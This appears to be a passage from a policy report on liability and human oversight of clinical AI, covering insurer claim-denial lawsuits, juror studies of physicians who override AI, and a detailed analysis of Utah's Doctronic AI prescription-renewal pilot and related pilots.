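The European Commission's *Essential Services* treats AI that assesses applications for public healthcare benefits as high-risk under the EU AI Act, even if a case handler makes the decision. But the Act's insurance category covers only risk assessment and pricing, so it excludes claims management by health insurers. An algorithm that helps a private insurer refuse a claim may therefore face less regulation under the Act than one that sets premiums.

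### What the lawsuits have established

The best-known American case is about nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Families of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage members sued in 2023, alleging that the company used the tool in place of physicians' judgement. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and good faith continue. The contract claim could proceed partly because the company's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

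At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the algorithm wrongly denied anyone care. The often-repeated allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate is based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At that rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The error rate among the other 99,800 denials could be much lower or just as high.

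A lawsuit against Cigna concerns whether doctors meaningfully reviewed claims before rejecting them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the insurer's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software flagged a mismatch between diagnosis and test. Cigna disputes this account and says the software is simple sorting technology, not AI. A federal court in California allowed part of the lawsuit to continue in 2025 without deciding whether the allegations were true. If they are, a law that requires only a doctor's signature would have done little for these patients. Stanford HAI's *Healthcare AI Policy* summarises work by Mello and colleagues that raises the same concern about the people "in the loop" of insurers' AI systems.

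### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Physicians who override an agent may worry about a malpractice claim, which in the United States usually depends on whether they acted as a reasonable physician would have. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a story about a cancer drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged physicians more favourably if they had accepted the advice. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose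 did not similarly improve participants' judgments of physicians.

In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

| What the AI had done | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

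An AI that made the same mistake did not clearly help the radiologist compared with using no AI. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong tended to help the radiologist.

Together, these findings give physicians a reason to follow the AI, particularly when it recommends standard care or flags a possible disease. A radiologist who dismisses a correct warning is more likely to lose in court, while one who orders an unnecessary follow-up scan will rarely be sued. Some physicians may therefore accept warnings they think are wrong, which would protect them but subject healthy patients to unnecessary follow-up.

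The physician with the blocked antibiotic can't avoid this problem by deferring to the software, because the agent recommends the drug and the rule blocks it. A lawyer can cite the block if the physician releases the drug and the patient bleeds, or the agent's recommendation if the physician chooses a weaker drug and the patient dies of pneumonia. Recording the reason for the choice and the monitoring plan is probably the best defence in either case, and may also improve the decision.

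These experiments used short written stories, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Most claims never reach a jury. But lawyers consider likely verdicts when they negotiate settlements, and physicians may change their behaviour simply because they expect to be blamed.

Patients can also sue the hospital or the vendor. American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, which makes claims against vendors harder. The EU's revised product liability rules explicitly cover software and are due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proving one excessively difficult.

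### Does a duty to oversee protect patients or shift blame?

People who favour a legal duty of oversight argue that a patient needs someone with the power to stop a bad order, and that hospitals under pressure to save money won't pay for that person unless the law makes them. A named overseer also gives the patient somebody to question afterwards. The insurance cases support this argument, because the patients in them are asking for the individual judgement their plans promised.

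Critics reply that the overseer may get the blame without real control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a related objection, that many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it.

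AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, proposes oversight at four points:

- **Design:** clinicians and patients help to develop the tool.
- **Clinical use:** clinicians accept, change or override its output.
- **Governance:** an institution decides what to deploy and on what evidence.
- **Learning:** somebody monitors the tool after deployment and answers for changes to the model.

It also calls for humans, not only a second AI, to review a system's explanations. It proposes the strictest regulation for fully autonomous systems and favors federal law over a patchwork of state rules, such as Utah's waiver for prescription renewals.

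Spreading oversight in this way would reduce the burden on the bedside physician, but AMIA does not say who should pay when a patient is harmed. It asks policymakers to clarify liability after more testing. It also notes that software with a clinician in the loop is generally seen as lower risk. If regulators accept that too readily, a vendor can get lighter regulation by adding a clinician who doesn't have time to review the software's output.

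A 2026 proposal by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, as described by Penn LDI, takes a different approach. A federal office would license autonomous clinical AI for a defined scope, after exams and a period of supervised practice. The institution deploying the AI would have substantial responsibility, including for testing it on local patients and arranging escalation. This would put more of the burden on an organisation that can change staffing and software, although a small rural clinic might struggle to do the testing.

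A duty to oversee seems fair only when the overseer could have prevented the harm. In the warfarin case, that would divide responsibility roughly as follows, as a matter of fairness and not of current law:

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
| --- | --- |
| The agent misread a clear note about a recent stomach bleed | The vendor |
| The hospital's override screen left out the latest INR | The hospital |
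| The physician had 60 blocked orders to review in an hour | The hospital |
| The physician saw the recent bleed and released the drug without a plan | The physician |

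## Prescription renewal by AI in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through an AI agent from the company Doctronic. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients choose a medicine from a list, answer a few questions and pay $4. The state waived some of its licensing rules to allow the trial, which combines fixed limits, escalation, physician review and sampling with real patients.

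### What the agent may do

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Despite its title, both sides signed it in October 2025. The agent may renew an existing prescription from a licensed clinician for another 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid. The agreement lists 192 medicines in nine classes. The state has since removed two, the headache drug butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

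Under the agreement, a request runs like this:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose.
3. The software searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription.
4. The agent asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and blood tests.
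5. The agent either recommends the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

The case of the blocked antibiotic couldn't arise here, because neither warfarin nor trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is on the list. A patient on warfarin could still ask to renew naproxen, a listed painkiller that also raises the risk of bleeding, and the agent would have to detect the warfarin in step 3 or 4. Nobody can override the list, but that matters less than it would in a hospital, because a patient who needs an unlisted drug can still go to a doctor.

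These events send a case to a physician:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.
- The request falls outside established guidelines.
- The case is more complex than a preset threshold allows.
- The agent finds conflicting information.
- The patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug.
- The patient asks for a physician, which they may do at any point.
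- A pharmacist has a concern.

A program can check the first trigger. "Complexity" is much vaguer, and the agreement calls the thresholds "predetermined" without giving any, so an outsider can't tell whether the agent escalated when it should have.

Each renewal is labeled as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician licensed in Utah. This power is important because pharmacists will be the only professionals who handle every renewal once physicians stop reading them all. But a pharmacist who sees the prescription and not the conversation is better able to catch a drug interaction than a side effect the agent failed to ask about.

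### Three phases of review

| Phase | Cases, in the signed agreement | Physician review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The state later changed the first count so that each group of medicines must now reach 250 filled prescriptions and get state approval before moving to phase two. The FAQ does not mention a similar change to the next 1,000.

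The trial was still in phase one about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients.

Counting by group improves on the original rule, under which 250 patients renewing statins and blood pressure pills could have moved the blood thinners into phase two as well. But it may not go far enough, because the FAQ doesn't define the groups. If they follow the nine classes in the agreement, apixaban and rivaroxaban share a group with aspirin, and aspirin renewals could make up most of the 250.

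By the sampling bound for audits, a true fault rate of up to 1.2% would still be plausible after 250 clean cases. After 1,250 clean cases, the bound falls to about 0.24%. Phase one can therefore expose a common mistake, such as repeatedly misreading labels, but it provides little evidence about a rare and dangerous one. Physicians in phase one also judge a renewal before the patient has taken the pills, so they can't see harm that takes months to develop.

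### The first five months

In May, the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its decisions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report from the sheet that the first physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations and considered 69% of the escalations appropriate. For the other 9% of recommendations, the first physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians agreed with 97% of the recommendations.

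The percentages have different denominators, so it helps to apply them to 1,000 cases:

| What happened | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Agent recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Neither agreed | 22 |
| Agent escalated | 280 |
| Physician considered the escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Physician considered it overly cautious | 87 |

The company has publicly cited the 97% as its rate of agreement with human doctors. That figure is generous because only the cases the first physician questioned went to a second one, so a second opinion could only raise it. Second physicians would probably have questioned some of the 655 approved renewals if they had read those too.

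The choice of figure also affects how well the agent seems to escalate. If the agent should have escalated every case in which a physician wanted more information, it escalated 193 of 258 such cases (75%) by the first physician's judgment. If only the 22 cases that neither physician accepted count as misses, it escalated 193 of 215 (90%).

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Comparing the AI with reviewers is fairer than expecting perfection, but it is a weak test, because two physicians who each approved 91% of renewals at random would agree about 84% of the time.

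The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never learned that a patient's kidneys were failing, the reviewer might not have known either, and both would have approved the drug. The data are reasonable evidence that the agent draws sensible conclusions from its interviews, but much weaker evidence that it collects the relevant information in them.

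The 87 overly cautious escalations are the least worrying result in the table. Under the cost test for escalation, a review that changes nothing can still be worthwhile, and the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. If it does, the state should treat the tuned system as new, because the first 250 reviews covered the earlier version.

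The 22 cases matter more in phase three, when only 5% to 10% of renewals are reviewed. If the pattern held and the agent recommended 1,000 renewals a month, neither physician would have approved about 30 of them without more information. The review sample would include two or three of those, and the rest would be issued without review. Most might be harmless. In an early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the risk in the disagreements was no higher than "minor-to-moderate", but Doctronic had made that rating itself, using a published scale.

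### Fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests

On 22 October 2026 the radio station KUER published figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from the state. The figures show that Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic.

The 72% most likely covers only requests that reached a recommendation or an escalation, since 72% of all 2,317 requests would be nearly 1,700, which would contradict the data sheet. The agent turns patients away earlier if it can't verify their identity or match the name on the label, and others presumably give up partway or want a drug that isn't on the list. If the 600 completed renewals were 72% of the requests that reached a decision, about 830 requests would have got that far and nearly 1,500 would have ended earlier. This is an inference from two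 published figures, and physicians may also have finished some requests that the AI started.

If it is right, the service is less useful to patients than it appears from the 72% figure, and identity and paperwork checks stop far more people than clinical caution does. The state might want to find out who the people stopped by these checks are, because someone who has lost the bottle or struggles with the photo may be the kind of patient the trial is meant to help.

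The same figures include 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns, in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were completed renewals, they make up a little over 2% of that group, close to the 3% in the five-month data. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's results for the state.

### Is a renewal a clinical decision?

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill calls for reassessment, because a clinician may need to adjust the dose or may notice a side effect or new interaction. Without reassessment, they said, patients can stay on outdated treatment for years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking only for himself, told the Associated Press that patients' health has often changed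 when he sees them after six months. The American College of Physicians has also argued that renewals involve hidden clinical judgement.

The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. This is a good answer for phase one, but the board's objection is strongest for phase three, where the state promises only that safety will be demonstrated first, with random sampling afterwards. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

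Their disagreement is largely about what data the agent can access. Nonalgorithmic quotes Jaiswal and colleagues, who wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it doesn't reliably show lab results, blood pressure readings, a new diagnosis or a note that a doctor meant to stop the drug.

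The state took up this problem in May, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which compares three options:

| Option | What it would require |
| --- | --- |
| A | No renewal unless the agent can retrieve the patient's health record or the patient accepts a free video visit |
| B | The agent recommends one of these, and records the reason if the patient declines |
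| C | No change |

The memorandum recommends B. Its best argument is that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Covering doctors process queues of refill requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or of the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. The memorandum also concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is all the trial covers.

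Two of the memorandum's other arguments are weaker. It argues that a strict requirement would shut out the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider, but option A lets them have a free video visit, so it would shut out only those who refuse both. It also argues that the list already excludes drugs that need routine lab monitoring, but the list includes levothyroxine and sacubitril-valsartan, which patients can't take safely without blood tests, as Nonalgorithmic points out. The memorandum itself mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, another listed drug.

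The memorandum proposes much firmer rules for a few drugs, and these are its best part. Before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, the agent would have to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine or stool, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers, and recent or planned procedures. Any yes would send the case to a physician. Current lab results would have to be on file, and the patient would need to see a physician at about 90 days and have a review twice a year after that. These rules replace a vague trigger, "safety concerns", with conditions a program can check. The agent could no longer renew short courses of steroids, and chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

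Most of these checks still depend on the patient's answers. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible vulnerabilities under hostile use, and the state concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. That may be so, but a typical user who has run out of an antidepressant also has a reason to play down a side effect to get a renewal, and doing so takes no technical skill.

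### Whose name is on the prescription?

In its FAQ, the state promises that a physician is accountable for every order, because each renewal goes out under a licensed physician's name. The agreement weakens this promise. In it, the licensing division agreed not to discipline a physician for relying on the AI if the physician is only the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. A patient can still sue, but if no physician read the renewal, the signature identifies whose licence the company used without showing that anyone made a decision.

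Doctronic's terms of service were also a problem because they disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that companies in these pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, though at the end of August Jaiswal and colleagues still described a cap on damages and compulsory arbitration.

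Federal law is unsettled too. An agent that issues renewals on its own probably falls outside the exclusion for decision-support software, but Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

There is also no good evidence yet of how much patients benefit. The state had planned to measure most benefits in later phases. The memorandum cites an estimate that failing to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, but expired prescriptions are only one cause of that failure.

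### From renewing to prescribing

Michelle Mello of Stanford warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted AI tool without the scrutiny it first received, TechTarget reports. Utah has since widened its program, although each new use has its own agreement. In October, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the state had approved three more pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. The pilots cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the wider experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

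August AI and Legion Health have agreements for renewals, like Doctronic's. Nolla Health's goes further, because its AI may diagnose acne and issue the first prescription. The state limits it to mild cases in adults and to drugs applied to the skin, and has set stricter review rules:

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before release | One physician reviews each renewal | Two independent physicians approve each prescription |
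| To move on | 250 prescriptions in the group, and state approval | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stop over hundreds of cases |
| Next stage | Physicians review every renewal afterwards | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, afterwards |
| Long term | 5% to 10% sampled each month | At least 10% sampled each month, plus every reported injury or disagreement |

Nolla's system also returns to full physician review immediately after a severe injury. Doctronic's signed agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no minimum the company must meet.

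The 95% threshold is a clear advance, but the state will have to specify how to count agreement between physicians and the AI. Doctronic's agent would have failed with 91% agreement if only the first physician's view counted, and passed with 97% if agreement from either physician was enough. Two physicians will see every Nolla prescription, so the state could set a stricter test by requiring both to agree with the AI.

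"No missed hard stop" is also easier to guarantee for some patients than for others. The software must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and it can apply those rules exactly if the patient answers truthfully. It must do the same for severe acne, which the rule defines as a score above 3.5 on a standard scale. But someone has to grade the skin first, and if the AI gives a severe case a 3, the software won't apply the hard stop.
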